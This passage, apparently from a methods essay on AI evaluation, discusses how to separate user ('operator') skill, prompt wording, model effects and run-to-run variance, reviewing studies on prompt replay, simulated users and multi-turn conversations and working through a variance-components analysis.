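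Riedl and Rosas also estimate the benefit of AI to people with a perspective-taking score of zero at −0.07, with an interval from −0.84 to 0.70. They conclude that these people get no benefit, but the interval includes a substantial one. Riedl and Weidmann also found that the quality of the AI's replies varied with moment-to-moment changes in a user's perspective-taking. Operator skill has to persist, so these changes within one person don't count as skill.

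### Rating people and agents together

Shao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *CollabSkill*, studied 93 US workers and five newer AI agents on professional tasks that produced documents such as spreadsheets and slide decks. The workers completed 386 sessions, and two AI judges scored the results from 0 to 100. Shao and colleagues modelled each score as

y = s_A + s_H + ε

where s_A is the agent's skill, s_H is the worker's skill and ε is random error. They could separate the two skills because many workers used more than one agent. If a worker scores well with every agent, the estimate of s_H rises. If most workers score well with one agent, the estimate of its s_A rises.

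Among three agents with similar text-based interfaces, Claude Code ranked first when workers used them, followed by Codex and Gemini CLI. The order reversed when the agents did the tasks alone, with average scores of 79.4 for Gemini CLI, 78.0 for Codex and 77.2 for Claude Code. As in ChatBench, results without users did not reliably predict results with them.

The estimates of worker skill are less convincing. The formula has no term for task difficulty, although the study used 165 different tasks and matched them to workers by occupation. Someone whose occupation had easier tasks would therefore look more skilled. Workers also never did a task without an agent, so s_H includes their professional knowledge.

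Shao and colleagues report that the most skilled quarter of workers beat the same agent working alone in 74% of comparisons, while the least skilled quarter did in only 27%. But they appear to have used the same sessions to rank the workers and to count their wins. Suppose every worker has an equal chance of winning or losing each session, and the evaluator ranks them by their wins in four sessions, about the average number in this study. By luck alone, the top quarter would then win 81% of their sessions and the bottom quarter 19%. A fairer test would rank workers on half of their sessions and count wins in the other half.

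### Experience and subject knowledge

More persuasively, Shao and colleagues found that workers who said they were more familiar with language models tended to have higher skill estimates, with a correlation of 0.30. Workers answered the familiarity questionnaire before the sessions, so luck in the sessions is unlikely to explain the correlation. But familiarity accounts for only about 9% of the variation in the skill estimates (0.30² = 0.09). The number of messages in a session had almost no correlation with its score, so talking to the agent more did not seem to help.

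Anthropic (2026) found a similar pattern in conversations with Claude from February 2026. People who had signed up at least six months earlier had a success rate, as judged by Claude, about 5 percentage points higher than newer users. The difference was about 3 points among people doing the same narrow type of task, and about 4 points after further adjustments for the model, the type of use and the country.

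These adjustments cannot show that people learned from experience. Early users may have been more technical from the start, and people who got poor results may have left, as Anthropic acknowledges. Suppose half of new users succeed 60% of the time and half succeed 70% of the time, for an average of 65%. If three-quarters of the weaker group leave within six months, the average among those who remain will be 3 points higher, at 68%, even though nobody has improved. Following the same people over time would avoid this problem.

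Knowledge of the task may matter more than experience with AI. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions with its coding agent between October 2025 and April 2026. Claude read each session and rated how much the user seemed to know about the task. Novices succeeded, with firm evidence such as passing tests, in 15% of sessions. Users rated intermediate or higher did so in 28% to 33%.

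This kind of expertise belongs to a particular task, so it is not the same as operator skill. Under Anthropic's definition, a senior engineer asking a first question about the programming language Rust is a beginner. An accountant who can't program can still be an expert if they know exactly what a script must check. The ratings may also exaggerate the effect of expertise, because they partly depend on whether the user corrects Claude or Claude corrects the user, and that can depend on how well the session is going.

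### Evaluators as operators

People who run benchmarks are also operators. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) describes how government institutes in the US, the UK and Singapore tested the same model, Llama-3.1 405B, on the same benchmarks. The table shows their scores on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and SQuAD2.0, a reading test with some unanswerable questions.

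| Institute | GSM8K at first (% correct) | GSM8K after checking the code (% correct) | SQuAD2.0 (F1 score) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 89.9 | 96.2 | 77.5 |
| UK | 94.8 | 94.8 | 73.3 |
| US | 96.4 | 96.4 | 82.7 |

The institutes compared their code and transcripts for GSM8K and found that they differed in how they extracted the final answer and how long they let the model reason. After Singapore updated its result, the variance between institutes fell from 11.5 to 0.8 squared points. A gauge study would have counted almost all of the original variance as reproducibility, but the institutes removed it by correcting the procedure, without training or replacing anyone.

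The SQuAD2.0 scores differ because the US team asked the model to reason in steps and spent extra time improving its prompt, while the other two teams gave it basic instructions. The US team may have been more skilled at getting good performance from a model, or it may simply have had a different view of how much help a model should receive. With only three institutes and one approach from each, the results can't distinguish between these explanations. An evaluator could ask each team to aim for the highest score on several benchmarks, then check whether the same teams keep getting better results.

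Later exercises do not always allow such comparisons. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of whether AI agents would leak private information or assist with fraud in several languages. Singapore ran the main tests, and institutes with native speakers judged the results in their own languages. A difference between French and Japanese results could therefore come from the agent, the translation or the judges. The exercise also included cybersecurity tests run by three members of the network, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). That arrangement is better for comparing evaluators if they all run the same tests.

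### Simulated users and repeated runs

Recruiting people is expensive, so some evaluators use a second language model to play the user. Chang and colleagues tested this on questions from ChatBench. They told GPT-4o to act as a person trying to answer a question and compared its results with those of real users. Across questions, the correlation was 0.41 when the simulated user talked to GPT-4o and 0.39 when it talked to Llama-3.1-8b. Testing the models without a user gave higher correlations, of 0.49 and 0.61 respectively.

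The simulated user made too few human mistakes, so it overestimated how well people would do. Training it on real conversations from ChatBench raised the correlations to 0.63 and 0.65 on new questions. A trained simulator may help predict average accuracy, but building one still requires data from real people. Shao and colleagues also cite research showing that simulated users tend to be too cooperative and too similar in style.

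Even a simulator that predicts the average perfectly may not measure differences between people. Ten simulated conversations that use the same model and instructions are ten runs of one operator. Any variation between them is run-to-run variation, and the variance between operators is zero by design.

Brousse and Radpour (2026), in *Focus particles and scalar inferences across humans and language models*, show how misleading it can be to treat repeated runs of a model as if they were different people. They asked 108 people to rate, from 1 to 5, the ability of the person described in sentences containing the word "even" or "only". They also gave each prompt to Llama 3.3 70B 20 times at a temperature of 1. For sentences with "only", people's average rating was 4.31, while the model answered 5 every time. An evaluator who treated the 20 runs as 20 people would conclude that everyone agrees about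 these sentences.

Raising the temperature did not solve the problem, because the model's ratings on a subset of the sentences remained highly stable at temperatures from 0 to 2. Even if the ratings had varied more, the variation would have been random from one run to the next, whereas a skilled person does better than others on many tasks.

An evaluator could create lasting differences between simulated users by giving each one a fixed profile, such as an impatient beginner or a careful expert. But the variance between users would depend on which profiles the evaluator wrote and how many users had each one. The evaluator would need data from real people to check whether that variance is realistic.

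## Separating a person's wording from the rest of their skill

Skilled users get better results partly because they write better prompts, so wording and skill are not independent causes. Suppose Anna succeeds on 80% of tasks and Ben on 60%, but the gap shrinks to 5 points when both use prompts that someone else wrote. The other 15 points came from differences between their own prompts. Those points are an effect of wording, but they are also part of Anna's skill, because she will probably write better prompts than Ben next week too. An evaluator who attributes them only to wording will conclude that skill hardly matters.

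It is easier to ask where the difference between two people arises. A person's influence on the result passes through several steps:

person → information chosen → phrasing → output → follow-up → final answer

An evaluator can study each step by changing it and holding the earlier ones fixed.

| Step | How people differ | How to isolate it |
|---|---|---|
| Information chosen | Which facts they give the model | Add or remove one fact in a saved prompt and run both versions |
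| Phrasing | How they express those facts | Change the words, keep the facts and run both versions |
| Output | They don't, if the prompt is the same | Run the unchanged prompt many times |
| Follow-up | What they write after reading a reply | Give several people the same opening and reply, and let each continue |
| Final answer | What they conclude from the conversation | Give several people the same finished conversation and ask for an answer |

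### Replaying prompts on another model

The first three steps need only saved prompts. Replay means submitting a saved prompt again, to the same model or a different one, without involving the person who wrote it. Jahani, Manning and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems*, used replay to find out why people got better pictures from a better image model. The experiment ran in December 2023 on models that are now old, but its design would work for any model whose output can be scored.

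Jahani and colleagues asked people to reproduce a target picture by describing it to a model. Each person had 25 minutes and at least ten attempts. The researchers randomly assigned participants to OpenAI's DALL-E 2, the newer DALL-E 3, or a version of DALL-E 3 in which GPT-4 silently rewrote every prompt. Participants did not know which they had. The analysis covers 1,893 people. A program scored each picture by its similarity to the target, with 1 being a perfect match. Because the same prompt can produce different pictures, each prompt's score was the average across ten pictures.

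People using DALL-E 3 scored 0.0164 higher than people using DALL-E 2, or about 0.19 standard deviations. They could have done better because the model was better or because they wrote different prompts for it. To separate these causes, Jahani and colleagues ran the prompts from both groups on both models. They reran the original pairings at the same time as the new ones, so that changes to the service since the experiment could not affect the comparison.

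Let Q(m, w) be the average score when model m receives prompts written by users of model w. The total gain then splits into two parts:

Q(3, 3) − Q(2, 2) = [Q(3, 2) − Q(2, 2)] + [Q(3, 3) − Q(3, 2)]

The first bracket is the *model effect*, the gain from giving the old prompts to the new model. It was 0.0084, or 51% of the total. The second is the *prompting effect*, the further gain from using prompts that people wrote for the new model. It was 0.0079, or 48%. The percentages don't add up to 100 because of rounding.

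The prompting effect is much less certain than the model effect because it compares prompts from two groups of people, whereas the model effect compares the same prompts on two models. The prompting effect's p-value of 0.024 corresponds to a 95% interval of very roughly 0.001 to 0.015, so "about half" is a loose estimate.

The split also depends on which change comes first. This table gives all four averages relative to the old prompts on the old model:

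| Prompts written by | Run on DALL-E 2 | Run on DALL-E 3 |
|---|---|---|
| DALL-E 2 users | 0 | 0.0084 |
| DALL-E 3 users | 0.0020 | 0.0164 |

The new prompts barely helped the old model, and the gain of 0.0020 could easily be chance (p = 0.56). If we change the prompts first and the model second, the prompts account for only 12% of the total gain and the model for 88%. The split depends on the order because of an interaction of 0.0164 − 0.0084 − 0.0020 = 0.0060, which is 37% of the gain. This part appears only when the better model and the new prompts are used together, so it can't be attributed to either alone. A study that compares people's prompts should report all four averages, because a single percentage doesn't show the interaction.

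Even the prompting effect combines changes in wording with changes in information. DALL-E 3 users wrote prompts that were 24% longer, with almost the same proportion of nouns and adjectives as the shorter ones, so the extra words probably described more of the picture. Jahani and colleagues did not test which changes to the prompts caused the improvement.

Automatic rewriting can also change the information in a prompt. In their third group, GPT-4 rewrote the prompts, and people gained only 0.0069 over DALL-E 2 users, 58% less than people whose prompts went to DALL-E 3 largely unchanged. GPT-4 often added irrelevant details or altered the meaning. An evaluator who uses a model to standardise everyone's phrasing should therefore check that the facts stay the same.

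Jahani and colleagues also tested whether the gains depended on how well people performed. The model effect was smaller for better performers (p = 0.02), but the prompting effect showed no significant trend (p = 0.24). The nonsignificant result is only weak evidence that everyone benefits equally from adapting their prompts, because the two estimated trends were almost the same size and the one for prompting was measured less precisely.

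### Lucky and unlucky prompts

Running a prompt many times on one model shows whether its author was lucky. *STUDENTEVAL* (Babe, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) collected 1,749 prompts from 80 students who had taken only one programming course. Each student saw a Python function's name and inputs, along with a few examples of what it should return, and described the function in English. OpenAI's Codex wrote code from the description, and a program tested it. Students who failed could revise the description or move on. Each student attempted eight of the 48 problems.

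Babe and colleagues later ran each prompt 200 times on each of five other models. They counted a student as lucky if the prompt had worked during the experiment but succeeded in under 20% of the later runs. Nearly 10% of successful prompts were lucky on the smaller models, and under 3% on the larger ones. Bad luck, where a failed prompt later succeeded more than 80% of the time, was rarer. GPT-3.5 Turbo had one such prompt and StarCoderBase, an open model for writing code, had two.

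These figures reflect both luck and the effect of changing the model. A prompt that worked with Codex may fail on a smaller model because that model is weaker, which could explain why the smaller models appear to have more lucky prompts. Replaying the prompts on Codex would have separated the two effects.

The 20% and 80% limits also leave out many prompts that could have gone either way. StarCoderBase solved the problem from the same prompt 65% of the time on average when the student's first attempt had succeeded, and 8% of the time when that attempt had failed. One attempt is therefore informative about a prompt, but a prompt that succeeded once might still fail if the student tried it again.

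Some prompts that seem clear to a person are ambiguous to a model. One student's prompt explained which letters of a word to capitalise, depending on whether the word's length was odd or even. The prompt worked the first time, but StarCoderBase generated at least seven functions from it that behaved differently.

Babe and colleagues warn that a low success rate does not always mean low skill, since a student may explain a problem clearly in a style the model handles badly. If so, changing the style should raise the success rate.

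### Missing information and the wrong words

*Substance Beats Style* (Lucchetti, Wu and colleagues, 2024) tested this idea on the same student prompts. The prompts may fail because students have a poor grasp of technical vocabulary, as students and teachers often say, or because students leave out facts the model needs.

To test vocabulary, Lucchetti and colleagues picked 12 programming concepts and marked every word students used for them. They then replaced the words for one concept at a time, for example changing "integers" to "whole numbers". They tried 65 replacements on 953 prompts, with 200 runs of each version on two Llama 3.1 models. This tests phrasing directly because the author, the problem and the rest of the prompt stay the same.

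Replacing students' informal words with standard terms usually had little effect and did not reliably fix weak prompts. Only two replacements reliably raised the success rate, and each did so on only one of the two models.

Some replacements lowered success, but several of these changed the request as well as the words. Calling a list a "set" lowered success, and a set is a different data type in Python. Replacing "return" with "print" also lowered it, because printing an answer is different from returning it. Under a strict definition of wording, these are errors in the information the prompt gives, even though the student may see them as word choices.

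To study the information in students' prompts, experts listed the facts, or *clues*, needed to solve each problem and checked which ones each student had included. One problem asked for the total of a shopping bill with tax. A student described the calculation correctly but left out the rounding and failed some tests. The student then added that the result should have at most two decimal places, and passed.

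Across 303 sequences of attempts, final prompts succeeded 86% of the time when they contained every clue and 40% of the time when they lacked at least one. Some of the incomplete prompts succeeded only because the student had copied in the expected answers or because the function's name revealed the missing clue.

Students often responded to failure by rewording their prompts. Some cycled back to a wrong result they had already seen. Only 30% of sequences with such a cycle ended in success, compared with 72% of the others. Of the 44 sequences that escaped a cycle, 33 did so by adding a clue or giving more detail about one, and only seven by a trivial edit.

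The evidence about clues is weaker than the evidence about vocabulary because nobody changed the clues experimentally. Students who included every clue may also have written more clearly or had easier problems. The experts also chose the clues partly by looking at successful prompts, which makes a link with success more likely. A better test would be to add the missing clue to each failed prompt, delete one from each successful prompt, and run all the versions many times. I still expect information to matter more than vocabulary, since changing synonyms can't supply a missing instruction, such as to round to two decimal places.

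It is less clear how well these results apply to current models. Lucchetti and colleagues replayed prompts from early 2023 on models from 2024 and found the prompts still difficult. Newer models may guess missing details more often. Replaying the prompts, which are public, would test this, but it would not show how students would write for a newer model. For example, if a chatbot asked "Should I round the total?", many students would supply the missing clue.

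### Reading the reply and deciding

Even a perfect reply helps only if the person uses it. The medical trial by Bean and colleagues is useful here because it measured success at several steps.

The table shows how often each of the trial's three models named at least one relevant condition, first when it received the full scenario and then in conversation with a participant. The last column shows how often the model chose the right level of care from the full scenario.

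| Model | Relevant condition, full scenario | Relevant condition, in conversation | Right level of care, full scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 55.5% |

With GPT-4o, accuracy fell about 29 points before or during the conversation and at least 31 more by the final answer. In their final answers, participants using the models named a relevant condition less than 34.5% of the time. An evaluator who replayed participants' messages would see only the first drop.

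A control group used whatever they normally would at home, such as a web search. Their odds of successfully naming conditions were 1.76 times those of people using a model. The groups did not differ significantly in choosing the level of care, which participants got right about 43% of the time overall. The models' knowledge therefore did not guarantee that people would benefit from it.

The first loss has several causes. Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations, of which 16 began with incomplete information. The participant added symptoms later in only seven of those 16. Some participants asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be responsible, which limited what the model might suggest. The models also made mistakes. In two conversations, a model began with a correct suggestion and added wrong ones after the participant gave more details. Thirty conversations are too few to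 say how common each problem is. Replaying every opening message, once as written and once with any missing symptoms added, would measure how much of the loss comes from missing information.

The second loss may have occurred because participants seem to have had little idea which of the models' suggestions to keep, and the models did not make it clear. The models mentioned 2.21 conditions per conversation on average, of which 34% were correct, and participants listed 1.33. If participants had picked from the suggestions at random, they would have kept about 60% of them (1.33/2.21). Assuming each successful conversation contained one correct suggestion, which is close to the average, the share of people with a relevant condition would then have fallen from about 69% to 41%. The actual share was even lower.

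Testing this step on its own requires giving many people the same finished conversation. If their answers differ, neither the prompt nor the model's randomness can be the cause. The toxicity study in the previous section came close to this design because every participant judged ready-made conversations with ready-made advice.

### Why replay fails in a conversation

Replay worked for Jahani and colleagues because their image models had no memory of earlier prompts. In a conversation, a person's next message depends on the model's last reply. Suppose a person answers "Yes, within seconds" to a model's question about whether a headache came on suddenly. If we replay the first message, the model's question may be about medication instead, and the saved answer no longer makes sense. *Dialogue Evaluation with Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) calls this problem context mismatch. It proposes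 training a separate model on recorded dialogues to predict how often a new system would succeed. This avoids replaying the dialogues but relies on the predictions being right.

The order in which people give information also affects the result. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) tested this in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* with 15 models, 600 tasks and more than 200,000 simulated conversations. They split each task into short pieces. The model received either the original text, all the pieces at once as a list, or at most one piece per message from a simulated user.

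Models scored 95.1% as high with the list as with the original, so splitting and rephrasing the task had little effect. Scores fell by an average of 39% when the models received the pieces gradually. They tended to guess at missing details, propose a full answer too early and then stick to it.

Gradual delivery also made the results vary more between runs. Laban and colleagues ran each task ten times and measured the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles of its scores. This gap more than doubled, to about 50 points on a 100-point scale. Some of the increase came from the simulated user, which could use a different order or phrasing each time. But in a smaller test with both the model and the simulated user at temperature 0, the gap was still around 30 points.

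Run-to-run variance therefore depends on how a person uses the model as well as on the model itself. Someone who gives all the facts in the first message will see less variance than someone who gives the same facts over five messages. A study that estimates a single run variance for everybody will attribute part of the difference between these two people to chance.

Repeating the facts can recover some of the loss. When the simulated user ended the conversation with a message that restated everything, GPT-4o's average on four of the tasks rose from 59.1 to 76.6, still below the 93.0 it scored with the original text.

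Newer models also do worse after the first message. In *ThReadMed-QA* (2026), which uses real patients' questions and follow-ups, GPT-5's average score fell from 75.2 on the first question to 59.0 on the next. The follow-up questions may have been harder, which Laban and colleagues ruled out in their own study by keeping the task the same. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation* (2026) identifies another cause in systems that search documents. Splitting a question into conversational pieces changes which documents the search finds, even when the meaning stays the same.

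### Branching from a saved turn

An evaluator can avoid context mismatch by keeping a conversation up to and including one of the user's messages and regenerating only the next reply. Doing this many times measures how much the reply varies at random. The evaluator can also switch models to see how another model would have replied to the same conversation, or edit the user's last message to test the effect of its wording or information.

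In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues used this method at OpenAI to predict how often new models would misbehave. They took real ChatGPT conversations with an older model and had the new model write the next reply. They call this a single-turn approximation because it may miss how users and models adapt to each other over several messages.

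Williams and colleagues used a check that would be useful in any replay study. Their forecast for GPT-5.4 could go wrong because people had been talking to GPT-5.2, or because the test software differed from the real service. To separate these causes, they also had GPT-5.4 continue its own conversations, so any difference from its real behaviour had to come from the test set-up. The set-up caused the largest errors. One kind of misbehaviour was 21 times as common in reality as predicted, but with a perfect test set-up the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold.

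That result suggests saved conversations can remain useful for a similar, newer model. It is consistent with the large prompting effect for DALL-E 3, because Williams and colleagues counted rare misbehaviour rather than measuring how well people completed a task.

Agents are harder to branch because the files and websites they used may have changed. Williams and colleagues had a language model imitate the missing tools, and another model tried to tell the imitation from a real record. The second model mistook the imitation for the real record 11.6% of the time at first. Once the imitating model had access to the original conversation, the matching code and other records, this rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

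Branching can also show which of a model's replies made a conversation go wrong. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) did this in *What if LLMs Ate Their Words* with five models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.5. They took conversations in which a model had done worse than when it received the whole task at once. They replaced one of its earlier replies with "Acknowledged", kept the recorded user messages, and had the model regenerate its later replies. In 63.7% of 237 conversations, at least one such edit improved the result.

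This figure needs a comparison with unedited replays. Li and colleagues chose conversations that had gone badly and tried about six edits on each. If every new attempt had a 15% chance of doing better by luck, 1 − 0.85⁶ ≈ 62% of conversations would improve at least once. The models ran at temperature 0, which makes luck less likely but does not rule it out. A broader test avoids most of this problem because it was not limited to conversations that had gone badly. It replaced all of the model's earlier replies in 2,973 conversations, which raised the average score by only 0.027 on a scale from 0 to 1.

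Li and colleagues could reuse the later user messages because those messages mostly delivered facts from a prepared list. They note that their results exclude any change in what the user would have written. Changing what they write is a large part of real users' follow-up skill.

### Who writes the next message

To continue a real conversation after a new reply, someone has to write the next message. The original person remembers the first reply and may already know the answer. A different person brings different skill. A simulated user, like those in the previous section, is cheaper, but studies disagree about how well simulated users work.

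*SimulatorArena* (Dou, Galley and colleagues, 2025) compared simulated users with 909 real conversations about maths tutoring and writing documents. When the simulated users had profiles describing a user's background and writing style, their ratings of the AI assistants correlated with people's ratings at about 0.7. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) found that simulated users were more polite than people and asked more questions, and that they were especially poor stand-ins for speakers of African American Vernacular English.

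Simulated patients were poor substitutes for the human participants in Bean and colleagues' study. They named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, far more often than real participants did, and their scores across scenarios were unrelated to people's scores. They also varied too little. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten simulated patients chose the right level of care or all ten chose the wrong one.

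These findings are easier to reconcile if simulators are better at judging assistants than at making human mistakes. Dou and colleagues tested whether simulated users rate assistants as people do, which may require only recognizing a good reply. Bean and colleagues needed simulated patients that would leave out symptoms and overlook good advice. A simulator may therefore help compare two models, but measuring follow-up skill still requires people.

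One way to separate a person's wording from the rest of their skill is to save several openings, each with the model's first reply, and have every participant continue from all of them in random order. Since everyone starts from the same text, consistent differences between participants must come from how they follow up and what they conclude. Having the same people also judge some finished conversations would help separate those two skills. The main weakness is that participants may notice information missing from the saved openings that they would have left out of their own.

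## Calculating the variance components: a worked example

An analyst finds the variance components by comparing averages at different levels of a study. In this invented study, eight operators each attempt the same ten tasks with the same model. Each operator writes two prompts per task, and the evaluator runs each prompt five times. A scorer marks each of the 10 × 8 × 2 × 5 = 800 outputs from 0 to 100.

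Tasks and operators are crossed, and each prompt is nested within one operator and one task. The model for a score is the one from the section on gauge studies:

Y = μ + T + O + (TO) + Q + R

T, O, Q and R are the effects of the task, operator, prompt and run, and (TO) is the interaction of task and operator. The analysis treats all five as random.

### From averages to mean squares

Suppose the eight operators' average scores have a variance of 56. Some of that variance would appear even if the operators were equally skilled, because chance also affects each average.

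To find out how much, analysis of variance multiplies the variance of the averages by the number of scores behind each one. The result is a *mean square*. Each operator has 100 scores, so

MS_O = 100 × Σⱼ (Ȳⱼ − Ȳ)² / 7 = 100 × 56 = 5,600

where Ȳⱼ is the average of operator j and Ȳ is the overall average. The multiplication puts every source on the same scale. If runs were the only source of variation, all the mean squares would come out close to the run variance.

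The 7 is the number of *degrees of freedom*. The eight operators' differences from the overall average must sum to zero, so seven of them determine the eighth. The ten tasks have 9 degrees of freedom for the same reason, and the interaction has 9 × 7 = 63. Each of the 80 combinations of operator and task contains two prompts, which gives one degree of freedom per combination, or 80 in total. Each of the 160 prompts has five runs, which gives four degrees of freedom per prompt, or 160 × 4 = 640 in total.

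### Solving for the components

An operator's average contains ten interaction effects, 20 prompts and 100 runs. Averaging shrinks each of these sources, so the expected variance of the operators' averages is

σ²_O + σ²_TO/10 + σ²_Q/20 + σ²_R/100

The task effects drop out because everyone attempts the same tasks. Multiplying by 100 gives the *expected mean square* for operators, and the same reasoning gives the other rows.

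| Source | Degrees of freedom | Mean square | Expected mean square |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | 9 | 15,000 | σ²_R + 5σ²_Q + 10σ²_TO + 80σ²_T |
| Operator | 7 | 5,600 | σ²_R + 5σ²_Q + 10σ²_TO + 100σ²_O |
| Operator × task | 63 | 600 | σ²_R + 5σ²_Q + 10σ²_TO |
| Prompt within operator and task | 80 | 300 | σ²_R + 5σ²_Q |
| Run | 640 | 100 | σ²_R |

Each multiplier is the number of scores that share one level of the effect. That number is 80 for a task, 100 for an operator, 10 for a combination of the two and 5 for a prompt. The table for an ordinary gauge study in SAS's *The VARCOMP Procedure* has the same pattern without the prompt row. A textbook chapter by Maghsoodloo gives rules for writing out the rows from the model's subscripts for designs with other nested or fixed factors. Romanou and colleagues show that their split into task, prompt and run variance is also this kind of analysis,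 with prompts nested in tasks and no operators.

Setting each observed mean square equal to its expected value gives five equations, which the analyst solves from the bottom up:

- Run: σ²_R = 100
- Prompt: σ²_Q = (300 − 100)/5 = 40
- Operator × task: σ²_TO = (600 − 300)/10 = 30
- Operator: σ²_O = (5,600 − 600)/100 = 50
- Task: σ²_T = (15,000 − 600)/80 = 180

The total is 400. Lasting differences between operators account for 50 of the original variance of 56 between operators' averages, and luck and the other sources account for the remaining 6.

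| Component | Variance | Standard deviation (points) | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | 180 | 13.4 | 45% |
| Operator | 50 | 7.1 | 12.5% |
| Operator × task | 30 | 5.5 | 7.5% |
| Prompt | 40 | 6.3 | 10% |
| Run | 100 | 10.0 | 25% |

The expected mean squares also show how to test whether operators differ at all. If there were no lasting differences between operators, the operator mean square would have the same expected value as the interaction mean square, 600, so the correct test statistic is 5,600/600 = 9.3. An analyst who treated all 800 scores as independent would instead divide by the run mean square and get 56. That test would nearly always find a difference, because even equally skilled operators would produce a ratio of about 6. The program for a gauge study in course notes from Purdue University tests both operators and parts against the interaction.

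### Reading the result

In gauge-study terms, repeatability is 100 and reproducibility is 50 + 30 + 40 = 120. The gauge percentage is 100 × √(220/400) = 74%, and the number of distinct categories is 1.41 × √(180/220) = 1.3, which rounds down to one. A single score from one person is therefore a poor measure of how hard a task is.

Whether the prompt component counts as repeatability or reproducibility is partly a matter of convention. JMP's grouping doesn't include prompts because factory measurements don't involve them. The same person wrote both prompts, so an analyst could add the 40 to repeatability. Repeatability would then be 140 and reproducibility 80, but the gauge percentage would still be 74%. Here the 40 belongs with reproducibility because a new prompt changes the conditions of the measurement.

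Prompts may account for more than 10% of the variance, because the prompt component measures only how much results differ between two prompts that the same person wrote for the same task. Suppose Anna always states the format she wants and Ben never does. Both of Ben's prompts omit the format, so comparing them doesn't show the effect of leaving it out. If the omission lowers his scores on every task, the loss is part of the operator component. If it lowers them only on tasks with an unusual format, the loss is part of the interaction.

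Operators in this study don't read replies or follow up, so they affect the output only through the prompts they write. All 120 units of reproducibility therefore come from prompts, and the 40 is the part that changes from one prompt to the next. A good shared template might remove much more than 40. The calculation doesn't show how much of the 120 comes from wording and how much from information. Separating the two requires edited prompts like those in the previous section.

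The estimate of 40 for the prompt component is also too low if people copy their first prompt when they write the second. If the two prompts were identical, the prompt component would be zero and its 40 units would move into the interaction, raising it to 70.

Each component is also an average. A run variance of 100 could mean that every task has that variance, or that half the tasks give the same score every time and the other half have a variance of 200. When Messing analysed safety ratings by category, the variance between repeated ratings ranged from 0.001 for specialised advice to 0.033 for sex crimes. Evaluators should check the run variance of individual tasks before applying one figure to all of them.

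### What a smaller study would merge

Suppose each operator had written one prompt per task and the evaluator had run it once. The study would have 80 scores and three mean squares, with these expected values:

- Task: 170 + 8 × 180 = 1,610
- Operator: 170 + 10 × 50 = 670
- Residual: 30 + 40 + 100 = 170

The analyst could still recover the 180 for tasks and the 50 for operators, but the rest would merge into a residual of 170. The analyst could easily mistake all 170 for model randomness, which accounts for only 100.

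Running the single prompt five times would separate out the run variance of 100 but leave the prompt and interaction variances combined at 70. Writing two prompts and running each once would separate out the interaction variance of 30 but leave the prompt and run variances combined at 140. Separating all three requires at least two prompts, each run at least twice.

Each run also has to be a new response from the model. *Ask Which, Not How Good* set out to measure how consistently language models score the same answer by collecting three ratings of each. At first, 99.8% of the repeated ratings were exact copies, because a gateway between the researchers and the models was storing responses and reusing them. The variance between repeats therefore came out as zero. In the worked example, the same fault would reduce the run component from 100 to 0 and raise the prompt component from 40 to 140,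 because each prompt would have only one real output, copied five times. The researchers found the problem because they had recorded an identifier for every response.

### The same analysis as a mixed model

Most analysts would give the 800 scores to a program that fits a *mixed model*, which is a regression with both fixed and random effects. In the notation of lme4, a package for the statistical language R, the model is

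`score ~ 1 + (1|task) + (1|operator) + (1|task:operator) + (1|task:operator:prompt)`

The first 1 is the overall mean. Each term in brackets gives every level of a factor its own random shift, and a colon marks a combination of factors. The program adds the run as the residual. Messing uses the same notation.

If every operator's prompts are numbered 1 and 2, the term `(1|prompt)` would make the program wrongly treat all prompts numbered 1 as the same prompt. It would then estimate the general difference between first and second attempts, which is a practice effect. The long combination in the formula avoids this. An analyst who expects practice to matter can add the attempt number as a fixed effect.

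Programs usually estimate the components by *restricted maximum likelihood* (REML). Ordinary maximum likelihood finds the values that make the observed scores most probable, but its variance estimates tend to be too small, for the same reason as the uncorrected run variance in the section on identical prompts. For scores of 4 and 6, it gives a variance of (1 + 1)/2 = 1. REML uses only the differences between scores, which do not depend on the mean, and gives (1 + 1)/(2 − 1) = 2.

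*Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026), a study of disagreement between language models that score the same texts, traces REML to papers by Patterson and Thompson in 1971 and Harville in 1977. Every model scored every text, and the paper notes that in such a balanced design the mean squares give the same components as REML. The worked example is balanced too, so the formula above would return 180, 50, 30, 40 and 100. SAS's *Variance Components Method* also uses REML for factory gauge studies, with part, operator and their interaction as random effects.

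### Missing scores

Real studies rarely stay balanced, because people leave early or a provider returns an error. An operator who never reached the three hardest tasks will have a higher average than the others, so the operator mean square will include some of the task variance. The simple multipliers in the table also no longer apply. REML handles this better because it estimates the task and operator effects together, which accounts for the operator's easier tasks.

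It also lets the analyst keep incomplete data. *Safety Under Scaffolding* had no valid results for Gemini 3 Pro on one of its benchmarks. The main analysis used mean squares, which required leaving that model out. It gave a generalizability coefficient of 0.25 for the other five models, with an interval from 0.00 to 0.88. REML could include all six models and gave the estimate of 0.37 mentioned earlier, but its interval was just as wide.

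Separating two variance components requires pairs of scores that share one grouping but not the other, as Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026) explain in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*. They analysed 29,923 results from 54 models, 13 scaffolds and nine benchmarks, with most combinations missing. Nine models appeared on every benchmark, which helped to separate a model's general ability from its strength on a particular benchmark. But 11 of the 13 scaffolds appeared on only one benchmark each, so the evidence for separating a scaffold's general effect from its effect on a particular benchmark came mainly from the other two.

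The same rule applies to operators. If each operator attempted only one task, nobody could separate their general skill from their skill at that task. If four operators did tasks 1 to 5 and the other four did tasks 6 to 10, a gap between the groups could come from the operators or the tasks. Giving all eight operators two or three tasks in common would allow the groups to be compared on the same tasks.

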